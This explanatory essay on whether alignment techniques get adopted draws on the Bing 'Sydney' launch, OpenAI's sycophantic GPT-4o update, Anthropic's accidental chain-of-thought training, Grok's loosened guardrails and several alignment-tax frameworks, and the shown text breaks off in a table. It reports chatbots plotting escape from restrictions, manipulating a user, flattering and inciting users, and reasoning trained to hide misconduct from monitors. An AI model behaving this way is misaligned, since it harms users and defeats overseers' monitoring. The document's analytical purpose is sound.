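# Will aligned AI systems be used? Adoption as a problem distinct from technical alignment

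## What is the adoption problem, and how does it differ from technical alignment?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. The adoption problem is that even when this research succeeds, the companies that build AI, the organisations and people that use it, and the governments that oversee it may not apply the resulting methods or choose the systems those methods produce. Progress on one problem therefore does not guarantee progress on the other.

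Microsoft's launch of a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023 is close to a pure example of the adoption problem. The chatbot, also known as Sydney, ran on a version of GPT-4, a language model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI. By then the industry could make such models better behaved with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises a later Wall Street Journal story, which reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down because the model needed more training. Microsoft went ahead, and early users met a chatbot that argued with them, plotted ways out of its restrictions and tried to talk a New York Times columnist into leaving his marriage, according to Engadget's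 *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) concluded from outside the company that Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques, particularly RLHF, to make the chatbot less blatantly misaligned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a more favourable account. He told Wired, in an interview quoted on the site of HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, that Microsoft had at first held the chatbot back to build a "safety harness". The company therefore did some safety work, and the two accounts differ on whether it did enough, but in neither was it waiting for a scientific discovery.

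### What the terms mean

An aligned system is an AI system that tries to do what the people it works for intend, even if it sometimes misreads an instruction or lacks the skill to carry it out. Technical alignment is research on how to build, train and check systems so that they are aligned, and an alignment technique is any method of training, testing or monitoring that serves this end. Adoption is the use of these techniques by developers, and of aligned systems by those who deploy and use AI. The post *Assuming misaligned AI is a risk, is technical AI alignment enough* expresses doubt that anyone will coordinate on implementing technical alignment while the incentives around profit, power and attention stay as they are.

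Guest and colleagues sort definitions of alignment into three clusters. Minimal definitions, including the one above, concern whether a system behaves as a particular actor, such as its developer or user, intends. Maximal definitions require morally good outcomes, while hazard-focused ones require only that the system avoid certain dangerous failures. *‘AI Alignment’ Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a realistic intervention can promote alignment in one sense and work against it in another. A company and a critic using different definitions could then disagree about whether the company had adopted alignment, and both be right.

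Even within the minimal cluster, "the people it works for" may want different things. OpenAI gave GPT-4 one round of RLHF to make it as helpful as possible to users, then another to make it more harmless. A tester with access to the model between the two rounds found that it tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. That version was very well aligned with its user's wishes but poorly aligned with OpenAI's. Guest and colleagues measure alignment against the developer's intentions because companies with public chatbots generally limit what the chatbot will do for users.

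### Where alignment enters the making of a model

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow requests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains the models in ChatGPT. Engineers fine-tune the base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score each answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Developers apply alignment techniques when they choose the example responses and when they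 choose and weight the reward signals. They also apply them before launch, when staff run automated tests and experts talk to the model at length, and after launch, when monitoring tools flag what the model does in use. A company can leave out an alignment technique at any of these points.

### Who does the adopting

For the developer, who trains the model, adoption means building alignment techniques into training, testing and monitoring, and keeping them there when a deadline approaches.

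The deployer, such as a hospital or software firm, puts the model into a product or organisation. Deployers often cannot retrain the model, so for them adoption means choosing an aligned one, leaving its safeguards on and using it for work that someone has checked it for. One company may fill both roles, as OpenAI does by training its models and running ChatGPT. In the Bing case the roles belonged to different companies, and the developer gave the warning while the deployer decided to launch.

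Whether deployers adopt AI at all is a separate question from whether they adopt aligned AI, though the first limits the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes adoption speeds that vary widely. Coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Small and medium enterprises, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and computing infrastructure to deploy AI at all. Such firms are unlikely to run their own alignment tests and will probably accept however their supplier's system behaves.

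Users adopt an aligned system by preferring it to the alternatives and by not looking for ways around its safeguards.

The state buys and uses AI like any other deployer, and it also sets the terms on which everyone else decides. Guest and colleagues give one reason it might not want to leave the decision to developers, the "dangerous valley problem". If a system is very poorly aligned, even a purely self-interested developer will hold it back, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If the system is very well aligned, releasing it carries little risk of accidents or of misuse by customers. At intermediate levels of alignment, release can be worthwhile for the developer but not for society, since other people bear much of the remaining risk. Partial adoption of alignment measures can therefore be worse than none, because it can lead a developer to release a dangerous system it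 would otherwise have held back.

Researchers have begun to divide their work in a similar way. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems that comply with the law, assigns evaluations and technical interventions mainly to technical researchers, and the institutional frameworks that would help adoption mainly to researchers in governance and law. It predicts that the best projects will come from collaboration between the two groups.

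### Four ways a working technique can fail to matter

An alignment technique can do everything its inventors claim and still have no effect in practice. Developers may never apply it, or someone may apply it and later remove it. People who are offered the aligned system may choose another, or they may use it outside the conditions in which researchers showed that the technique works.

A technique can go unused without anyone making a decision like Microsoft's. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was also researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but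 by its account that work was not yet part of the deployment process, and no pre-launch test tracked sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* contrasts this gap with the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement". Nobody seems to have rejected a sycophancy test, but the research had not been passed from one part of the company to another.

A developer can also intend to take a precaution and fail to carry it out. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of misconduct. If the training reward depends on the content of that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes misconduct harder to detect. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research,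 reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accidentally used such a reward in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. Redwood treats it as a process failure of a kind that would be far more serious with more powerful systems.

When a developer knowingly leaves out a technique, the reason usually suspected is the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned alternative. Techniques with a higher tax may offer more protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) finds that some proposed high-tax techniques avoid failure modes that lower-tax methods in current use, such as RLHF, plausibly share.

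A developer can loosen or remove its own model's safeguards. xAI built its chatbot Grok to be "spicier" than its rivals, and according to ITPro's *What is AI alignment?*, loosening its guardrails led it to post antisemitic messages and instructions for assault, and to call itself "MechaHitler", before the company reined it in. People outside the developer can also remove safeguards if they have the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour. Guest and colleagues cite work from 2023 that removed most of the safety features from a large language model with a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers. So when a model's weights are public, other people can choose whether to keep the safeguards its developer adopted.

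Developers can also weaken a safeguard without removing it. The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together reduced the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The same update shows how people can pass over the better-behaved system. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the update had good scores and OpenAI launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The episode is weak evidence about what users want in the long run, because the test group was small and, as OpenAI concedes, the test lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. It is better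 evidence about how a preference for the worse system can affect a launch decision, because OpenAI measured short-term approval and let it outweigh the doubts of its own experts.

Use outside the tested conditions is harder to spot, because the developer has applied the technique and the tests went well. The news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over a long exchange. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates meant to catch risk that builds up gradually.

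The same difficulty has since arisen with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began limited internal use of a model trained to work on a problem for long stretches, they observed failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, then restored it in limited form after building new tests, improving the model's alignment on long tasks and adding monitoring that follows a whole course of action.

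Further training can also take a model outside tested conditions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports fixes for ten known failures, but it measured success on benchmarks, which are only proxies for real use, and did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer who applies such a fix and then trains the model extensively on programming, for example, would be relying on something the paper did not test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working within AI companies look for techniques that may stop working. The evaluators would run their own stress tests and ask technical staff whether they expect current techniques to remain reliable over the next three, six and twelve months.

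A technique that fails in long conversations is arguably also unfinished, and this is where adoption is hardest to separate from technical alignment. Guest and colleagues suggest that such techniques carry a further danger, and that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not fix Sydney, because RLHF would not necessarily have scaled to more capable systems. A well-mannered chatbot might have created a false sense of security, whereas Sydney caused little harm and made many more people aware of the problem.

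### What adoption does not settle

Even if every developer applied the best techniques and every customer chose the aligned product, people could still disagree about whose values a system should serve. For example, many chatbots refuse to use racist language even when the user wants it. The technique works, but the user and the company want different things. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats this as a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Matuschak raises the same reservation more bluntly in *AI alignment*, a short note on the technical problem, by asking "aligned with what?!"

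Adoption can also worsen a separate problem, which is misuse by the system's principal, the person or group it is aligned with. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. Their example is a totalitarian government that uses well-aligned AI for mass surveillance. Better alignment makes the system more useful to that government and less likely to backfire. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) asks which existing alignment techniques, if any, raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and by how much. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that methods for steering what a model says can serve a censor as readily as a safety team. The paper still opposes halting alignment research, because unaligned systems also hurt people and the stakes rise as systems act with less supervision.

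Harm can also come from many systems that each behave well. Suppose a hundred investment firms use trading systems, and each system does exactly what its firm wants, which is to sell quickly when prices fall. When prices drop, they all sell, each sale pushes prices lower, and the market collapses. Better alignment of the individual systems would not prevent this. Guest and colleagues do not analyze structural risk, which comes from how AI changes the competitive environment around it, but they expect many of the problems they describe to arise there too.

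## How has the AI safety literature drawn the line?

Suppose an AI lab knows of an alignment technique that works but launches its next model without it, because using it would take six more months and a rival is close behind. Few writers on AI safety would defend that decision, but some treat it as part of the alignment problem and others as a matter for governance. The classification matters because people who see it as an alignment problem may leave it to engineers who have no say over launch dates, while people who see it as a governance problem may forget that engineers can make the technique quicker to use.

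### Control and politics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in terms of principals, who delegate a task, and agents, who carry it out. According to a commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he saw two such relationships in a project to build a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people. The first is the familiar one between humans, in which the sponsors have to make sure that the engineers they hire act in the sponsors' interests. The second is between humans and the AI, where the same difficulty is called the control problem. An engineer who skips a safety technique without the sponsors' knowledge is an example of the first problem. In the example above, though, the sponsors may be the ones who want the early launch, and then neither relationship describes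 what went wrong.

By January 2017 Bostrom was pairing control with a broader problem, AI governance. His slides from that month list "solve scalable control" and "solve AI governance problem" among the things people could do now to make a good outcome more likely (Bostrom, 2017). *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, from the same year, defines the two sides more carefully. It describes the control problem as how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem as how to get the people and institutions that such AI makes powerful to use it for the common good.

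Bostrom treats a control technique that a developer skips as part of the control problem, not the political problem, which concerns what people do with the power that advanced AI gives them. He argues that if developers publish their code and findings, more of them stay near the front and the leader has less room to wait. He imagines one control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works, and another that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead could accept either, but in a tight race, using one might mean losing the lead to a less careful team. Neither the delay nor the slowdown changes what anyone knows about designing a safe system, so Bostrom's control problem covers both how to design one and whether the leading developer can use that design without losing its lead.

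### The careful project and the fast one

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two imaginary projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad rather than specialised abilities. Both projects have the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. It would therefore take at least three years if the other project takes two, and at least twelve if the other takes ten.

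He wrote for people who already accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, but doubted that alignment would slow a project down much. Part of his case comes from other kinds of engineering. NASA has written nearly bug-free code for some projects, at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and engineers check a space probe with extraordinary care because they cannot correct it after launch.

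Yudkowsky argues that a team that does not fully understand its AI system cannot tell in advance which part will fail, so it has to overengineer all of them. His list of likely delays includes a second AI that inspects the first, a refusal to run the code on Amazon's servers because the team does not trust Amazon with it, and human approval of every major step, which limits how fast the system can work.

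Yudkowsky measured none of this, and the 50% figure is his judgement. Parts of the list also assume an AI that improves its own design. He anticipated that objection and replied that anyone with a concrete plan for alignment will have their own list of time-consuming precautions, even if it differs from his. The weaker claim, that care takes noticeably longer, seems hard to deny for a system that has to work the first time in conditions nobody can test.

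The number matters less here than the assumption that both projects have the same ideas. Under that assumption, one project produces an unaligned system because it will not spend the time, not because it lacks a discovery. Yudkowsky does not discuss what would make a project choose the slower path.

According to Wiktionary, the earliest known use of the phrase *alignment tax* came two years later, in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Wiktionary defines the tax more narrowly than AI safety writers usually do, as a loss of capability in the AI. Jan Leike, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, later divided the tax into three. The word "tax" can mislead because much of what it covers is not money.

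### Christiano's diagram: paying the tax or reducing it

Paul Christiano's *AI alignment landscape*, posted in October 2019, reproduces the main slide from a talk he gave that year at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. The slide is a tree with "making AI go well" at the top and three branches below it.

Christiano's alignment branch covers only whether an AI tries to do what its operator wants. Competence is a separate branch, so he would still call a medical system aligned if it tried to help a patient but got the diagnosis wrong. The remaining branch, coping with the impacts of AI, includes most of what people call AI policy. It also includes problems that arise between many people and many AI systems even when each system does what its own user wants.

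Christiano placed the alignment tax under the alignment branch and divided work on it into two approaches, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* describes. One is to find ways to pay the tax, either by persuading individual actors to accept it or by helping groups coordinate so that they all can. The other is to reduce it, either by first advancing algorithms that are already easy to align, so that developers choose those first, or by making the algorithms developers already use easier to align.

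A simple inequality relates the two tasks. Let *T* be the tax on a technique and *W* the highest tax a developer will accept. The developer uses the technique if *T* ≤ *W*. In the opening example, *T* is six months and *W* might be two. An agreement with the rival could raise *W* to six, better engineering could reduce *T* to two, or a combination of the two could bring both *T* and *W* to four. If there is no tax, a developer has no reason to prefer the unaligned system, but if the tax is so high that the aligned system is useless, the developer can only choose between an unaligned system and no system.

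On this map, the lab that skips a known technique has failed to pay the alignment tax, which falls under alignment rather than coping with impacts. The alignment branch is therefore broader than technical alignment, which roughly corresponds to reducing the tax. People who hear that Christiano works on "alignment" could reasonably take the word to mean the whole branch or only the technical part.

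Rohin Shah, who summarised the slide for his *Alignment Newsletter*, noted beneath Christiano's post that strategy and policy work appears twice, once to improve our ability to pay technical taxes and once to handle the impacts of AI. He said better coordination often helps with both. His example was GPT-2, a text generator whose publication caused public worry in 2019. According to Shah, the worry allowed researchers to develop ways of detecting machine-written text, which he put in the tax-paying category, and to coordinate on when not to release a model, which he put under impacts. But policy work evidently does not divide neatly between the two branches. One could argue for the reverse of Shah's classification, since detecting fake text looks like coping with an impact and holding a model back is a burden on its developer.

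Shah also noticed that competence has no tax on the slide, which makes sense because most AI research already aims to make systems more capable, without any outside push. He guessed that the impacts branch lacks a tax only because there wasn't room for it. He agreed with Christiano that the system's motivation is the main thing to get right, since a system trying to do what people want will hopefully check with them before doing anything unusual and irreversible. But Christiano mostly had learning systems in mind, and Shah was unsure whether even the upper levels of the tree would suit powerful AI built on logical deduction. Andrew Critch and David Krueger have a more basic objection, that starting from the relation between one system and one user is too narrow.

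### Governance as the conditions under which people build

Researchers in AI governance drew the same line, starting from policy. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a chapter first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked what good policy would look like if superintelligence were on its way, without arguing that it is. Their list of ways to reduce the risk includes basic research into control methods that scale, encouraging AI builders to use appropriate techniques, and creating conditions in which people develop AI with care. They thus treat getting builders to use what researchers have found as a separate task from the research.

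Bostrom and colleagues later return to this as a coordination problem. They write that in a race, developers may invest less in safety research, accept shorter delays for installing and testing control methods, and have less opportunity to rely on methods that use a lot of computation. The first effect can leave safety techniques undiscovered, and the other two can leave known techniques unused.

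Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, set out a research agenda for the emerging field in *AI Governance* (2018). He assigns the technical questions of how AI is built to AI safety, and the institutions and contexts in which it is built and used to AI governance. Both fields therefore cover building, and the line separates the engineering from the conditions around it. Dafoe says governance tries to ensure that the people who build and use advanced AI have the goals, incentives, time, training, resources and organisational home to do so for the benefit of humanity. The lab in the example has the technique but lacks the time and incentive to use it, so its decision is a governance failure, even though it was made within an engineering project.

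Dafoe's agenda lists four sources of catastrophic risk. Only one is AI that is not fully aligned with human values, and Dafoe expects that risk to grow if labs and countries race, because safety measures plausibly take time and money. The others are lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, and competition that forces everyone to give up what they value in order to keep up. These three would remain even if every lab applied every known safety technique. Dafoe describes all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them.

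He writes that the right institutions are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks, and that without them it may take a "technical miracle". No institution can apply a technique that nobody has invented, so sufficiency is more plausible if good institutions could also stop people from building a system until the technique exists. The claim then depends on how long they could hold everyone back, which is much harder to be confident about.

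Dafoe (2020), in *AI governance*, a later essay with the same main title, divided the governance side again, into two problems. The first, "managing AI competition", is dealing with the strong reasons developers have to cut corners when they believe they are in a winner-take-all race. The second, constitution design, is deciding how a developer should share control over its superintelligence and the wealth it creates. Managing competition is close to paying Christiano's tax, and constitution design is close to what Bostrom had called the political problem.

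The essay, also published by the Future of Humanity Institute, treats safety and governance work as partial substitutes. Progress on managing competition lowers the burden on safety research and vice versa, as the inequality above suggests. The two can also be complements. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on limits if engineers find ways to verify what a rival is doing with its AI.

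Dafoe added that people tend to think of AI risks as misuse or accidents, which someone could have prevented by being better motivated, more cautious or more competent. He asks them to also look for structural risks, where no individual is clearly at fault, as with urban sprawl and the combustion engine. The lab's decision fits both descriptions. Its managers might have averted the accident by waiting, but the risk was also structural if any management in their position would have launched, because replacing them would then change little.

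### Whose goals the system serves

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, then at Oxford, draw a different line, between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects other people. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

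Two of their examples show the difference. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The program still discriminates, because it uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. Ted did not get what he wanted, so this is a failure of direct alignment. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. The system does what Mark wanted, so this is a failure of social alignment rather than direct alignment.

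Direct alignment can fail because the operator hasn't worked out what they want, because they haven't conveyed it correctly to the system, or because the system acts on it badly. Korinek and Balwit's main remedy is more robust implementation. Social alignment typically fails because what is good for one party is bad for the group, so it needs outside intervention through social norms, laws, markets and the design of the technology itself. Korinek and Balwit use welfare economics to describe an ideal version of social alignment that weighs everyone's interests, but they concede that nobody can reach it. In practice, society can rank only some outcomes against each other. For instance, most people might agree that an AI system should not defraud strangers but disagree about how it should discuss religion.

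When a lab skips an available technique, the resulting failure can be one of direct or social alignment. It is a direct failure if the lab's model ignores the lab's own instructions as a result, and a social one if the model obeys the lab but harms third parties. The paper's proposed remedies fit the first case poorly. The lab could have implemented alignment more robustly and chose not to, so inventing more robust methods would not obviously help, and a direct alignment failure can therefore have a cause that only governance can address.

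The scheme also doesn't treat deployers as a separate party. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and note that dividing these roles among several parties would complicate matters. In the Bing case, one would first have to decide whether the operator's goals are OpenAI's or Microsoft's.

### Before and after the first safe system

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI strategy, separates the problems by time. The first, which he calls the initial alignment problem, is for the world to reach the point where very powerful AI systems, at roughly human level, exist and are safe. The next, the deployment problem, is to reduce the risk that somebody deploys a dangerous system even though the basic technology for making a safe one exists.

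The second phase is nearly the adoption problem on a global scale. Karnofsky compares it to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the runners. Cautious developers have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough not to cause the disaster themselves. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, he would find the situation nerve-wracking, because many groups might try to build AI without that extra effort.

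He is very unsure how the difficulty divides between the phases. For AI at around human level, he thinks alignment could be trivial or extremely hard. If it is trivial, almost all the risk lies in deployment.

The phases are not fully separate. Karnofsky's deployment problem includes keeping systems aligned as they grow beyond human ability, which is technical work. Elsewhere he states the problem more generally as what a developer about to build extremely powerful AI should do, which makes alignment research one of several responses, alongside measures such as monitoring. Which phase the skipped technique belongs to can also depend on timing. The lab's decision to skip it creates a deployment problem if safe systems of that power already exist, but belongs to the initial phase if the lab's model would have been the first.

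Karnofsky adds that adopting alignment would have to mean more than making a system safe enough to sell. That may take much less work, and different work, than making sure the system carries no hidden risk of global catastrophe. A company could train its products to behave politely and helpfully, profit from them, and still skip the techniques that matter most for preventing such a catastrophe.

### What remains if alignment is solved

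Another way to draw the line is to assume that alignment has succeeded, so that every advanced system does what its creators intend, and ask which problems remain. One is coordination. Pressure to be first could keep developers from applying a known solution properly, and a responsible developer that slows down may simply lose ground to a careless one. A second is power, since whoever has such systems first might gain lasting military, economic or political dominance. A third is that if AI comes to produce all the wealth, ordinary people will lose the economic leverage that now gives others a reason to treat them well. Only the first problem concerns whether developers use alignment techniques, and the other two could arise even if all of them did.

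One can argue that the coordination problem solves itself if an unaligned system would destroy its own maker and the maker believes so. A lab that fails to use a working solution would then be in the same danger as a lab that never found one, so any lab that has the solution will surely use it. This argument fails if the system serves its maker well enough but hurts other people, as Mark's does. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what "alignment" means. If an aligned system acts in the interests of humanity, solving alignment takes care of much of the trouble over power and wealth, but it is less clear that self-interest will lead a lab to use the solution. If an aligned system obeys its creators, they have more self-interested reason to use it, but the rest of humanity gets fewer guarantees.

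Recent academic work does not agree on where to draw the line either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) draws it between professions, while LaCroix (2026) in effect makes adoption part of what "aligned" means. On his view, a developer who refuses to bear the cost of a technique is taking a position on what counts as aligned enough.

### One skipped technique, scheme by scheme

The table returns to the lab that knows a working technique and launches without it to save six months.

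| Scheme | What it separates | Where the lab's decision falls |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2017 | Control problem; political problem | Control, because the race took away the option of waiting |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | A careful project; a project that cuts corners | The lab is the second project, and the six months are what it saved |
| Bostrom and colleagues, 2020 | Research into control; getting builders to use it; conditions that favour care | Getting builders to use it, with the race as a likely cause |
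| Dafoe, 2018 | Safety, or how AI is built; governance, or the institutions and contexts around it | Governance, because the lab lacked time and incentive |
| Christiano, 2019 | Alignment, with a tax to pay or reduce; competence; coping with impacts | Alignment, as a tax that the lab did not pay |
| Dafoe, 2020 | Safety; managing competition; constitution design | Managing competition |
| Korinek and Balwit, 2022 | Direct alignment; social alignment | Direct if the model defies the lab, social if it obeys and others are harmed |
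| Karnofsky | Initial alignment problem; deployment problem | Deployment, unless no safe system of that power exists yet |
| What remains after alignment | Coordination; distribution of power; economic transition | Coordination |
| *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, 2026 | Technical researchers' work; governance and legal researchers' work | Mainly governance and law, which study the frameworks that help adoption |

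## What does it cost to use an aligned system?

The lab that launched without a working technique saved six months. Another lab might skip a technique because it makes the model worse at mathematics, or because it would take engineers and money that the lab wants to use elsewhere. Jan Leike treats these as three separate taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post circulating by January 2023. The performance tax is how much worse an aligned model performs than an unaligned baseline. The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a version aligned well enough to release.

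Leike argues that these costs hinder adoption even when a developer has no competitors. Customers value a weaker model less, a high development cost discourages investment, and each day of delay loses income, but only if customers would have paid for the unaligned model. Competition makes the costs a greater obstacle, and Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose safeguards interfered with some legitimate uses.

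Leike's figures are rough and describe an earlier generation of language models. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so the same work would take a smaller share of a larger model's budget, although a larger budget also justifies a larger alignment team. The delay fell from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three, because the team could reuse code and data. Leike did not expect reuse to keep working, because developers will want AI to help evaluate tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and the infrastructure for that was still under development.

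### Converting lost performance into computing costs

The importance of a three-point drop on a benchmark is hard to judge, so Leike proposes measuring the performance tax by the extra inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer) that the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it needs *T*% more, the tax is *T*%. For example, if the aligned model catches up only when it writes two answers and keeps the better one ("best-of-2"), it uses twice as much compute, so the tax is 100%.

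Leike's second example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% and gets a tax of 40%, but by his own definition it is 30%. Out of 100 tasks, 90 need one answer each and 10 need four, which makes 130 answers instead of 100. He counts all four answers as extra, but the unaligned model would also have to write one. In general, if a share *p* of tasks needs *n* answers each, the tax is *p*(*n* − 1).

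The measure works only where more computation can recover the loss. If the model always refuses a chemist's legitimate question, generating four answers instead of one does not help. Best-of-*n* also needs a way to pick the best answer, which is easy for an arithmetic problem but hard for an essay.

Under the formula, a very high tax can be affordable if it applies to few tasks. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research for each new generation of models. If the computation for that research would normally cost 1% of the new model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% raises it only to 11%. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this idea to AI work in general and proposes reserving expensive, specialised agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such agents cost eleven times as much as ordinary ones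 and did 1% of the work, the total bill would rise by 10%. But someone has to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance, and any they miss will go to ordinary agents.

### Taxes and competitiveness

Leike compares an aligned model with the unaligned version of the same model, but customers compare it with whatever else is available. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already compared systems with their rivals. It defines a system as performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if it is ready not much later.

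These categories resemble Leike's, but cost-competitiveness includes the cost of running a system, which the development tax leaves out. Using best-of-2 to make up for lost ability therefore turns a performance problem into a cost problem. A developer can also stay competitive despite a tax. If its unaligned model would be 20% better than the rival's, it can give up a tenth of that performance and still be ahead.

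The kind of competitiveness that matters most depends on the contest. Kokotajlo imagines an AI system that improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A rival project that takes 100 days longer to build its system then loses, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. If billions of AI agents take over the economy over several decades, such a delay hardly matters, but price and performance matter a great deal. If a few powerful factions spend years outmanoeuvring each other with AI advisers, the quality of the advice matters much more than its price.

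Kokotajlo used the scenarios to compare alignment proposals. He thought that training AI to have human values would take a long time to get right but would then add little expense and lose little performance, so it suited the gradual takeover. Another proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, trains AI to imitate humans and then scales it up. He expected it to be ready sooner but to be more expensive and less capable, which would matter less in the fast scenario. He called these judgements "mere hot takes", and they predate ChatGPT. They still illustrate why nobody can combine the three taxes into one figure without first deciding what kind of contest the developer is in.

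### InstructGPT

The early evidence on RLHF was encouraging. On prompts from OpenAI's playground, a site for trying out its models, human evaluators on average preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion and was far more expensive to run. They did so even when GPT-3 was given worked examples in its prompt. The training did make InstructGPT worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but according to Leike, mixing some of the original pretraining data into the fine-tuning removed most, though not all, of these losses.

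The model that people preferred therefore scored lower on benchmarks. Leike calls the tax on usability "quite significantly negative" for most purposes, but adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safety measures, which might have a positive tax.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging, which combines the weights of several models, was the best remedy they tested, but a slight drawback remained.

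### What safety training does to reasoning

Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, so these models have more ability that safety training could damage. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to reason. They fine-tuned two versions of it, each with five passes through 1,000 safety examples. The first version's examples came from DirectRefusal, a dataset that pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. The second version's came from SafeChain, which contains long reasoning.

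They then tested each version on competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and PhD-level science questions, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.70% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.80% |
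| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.80% |

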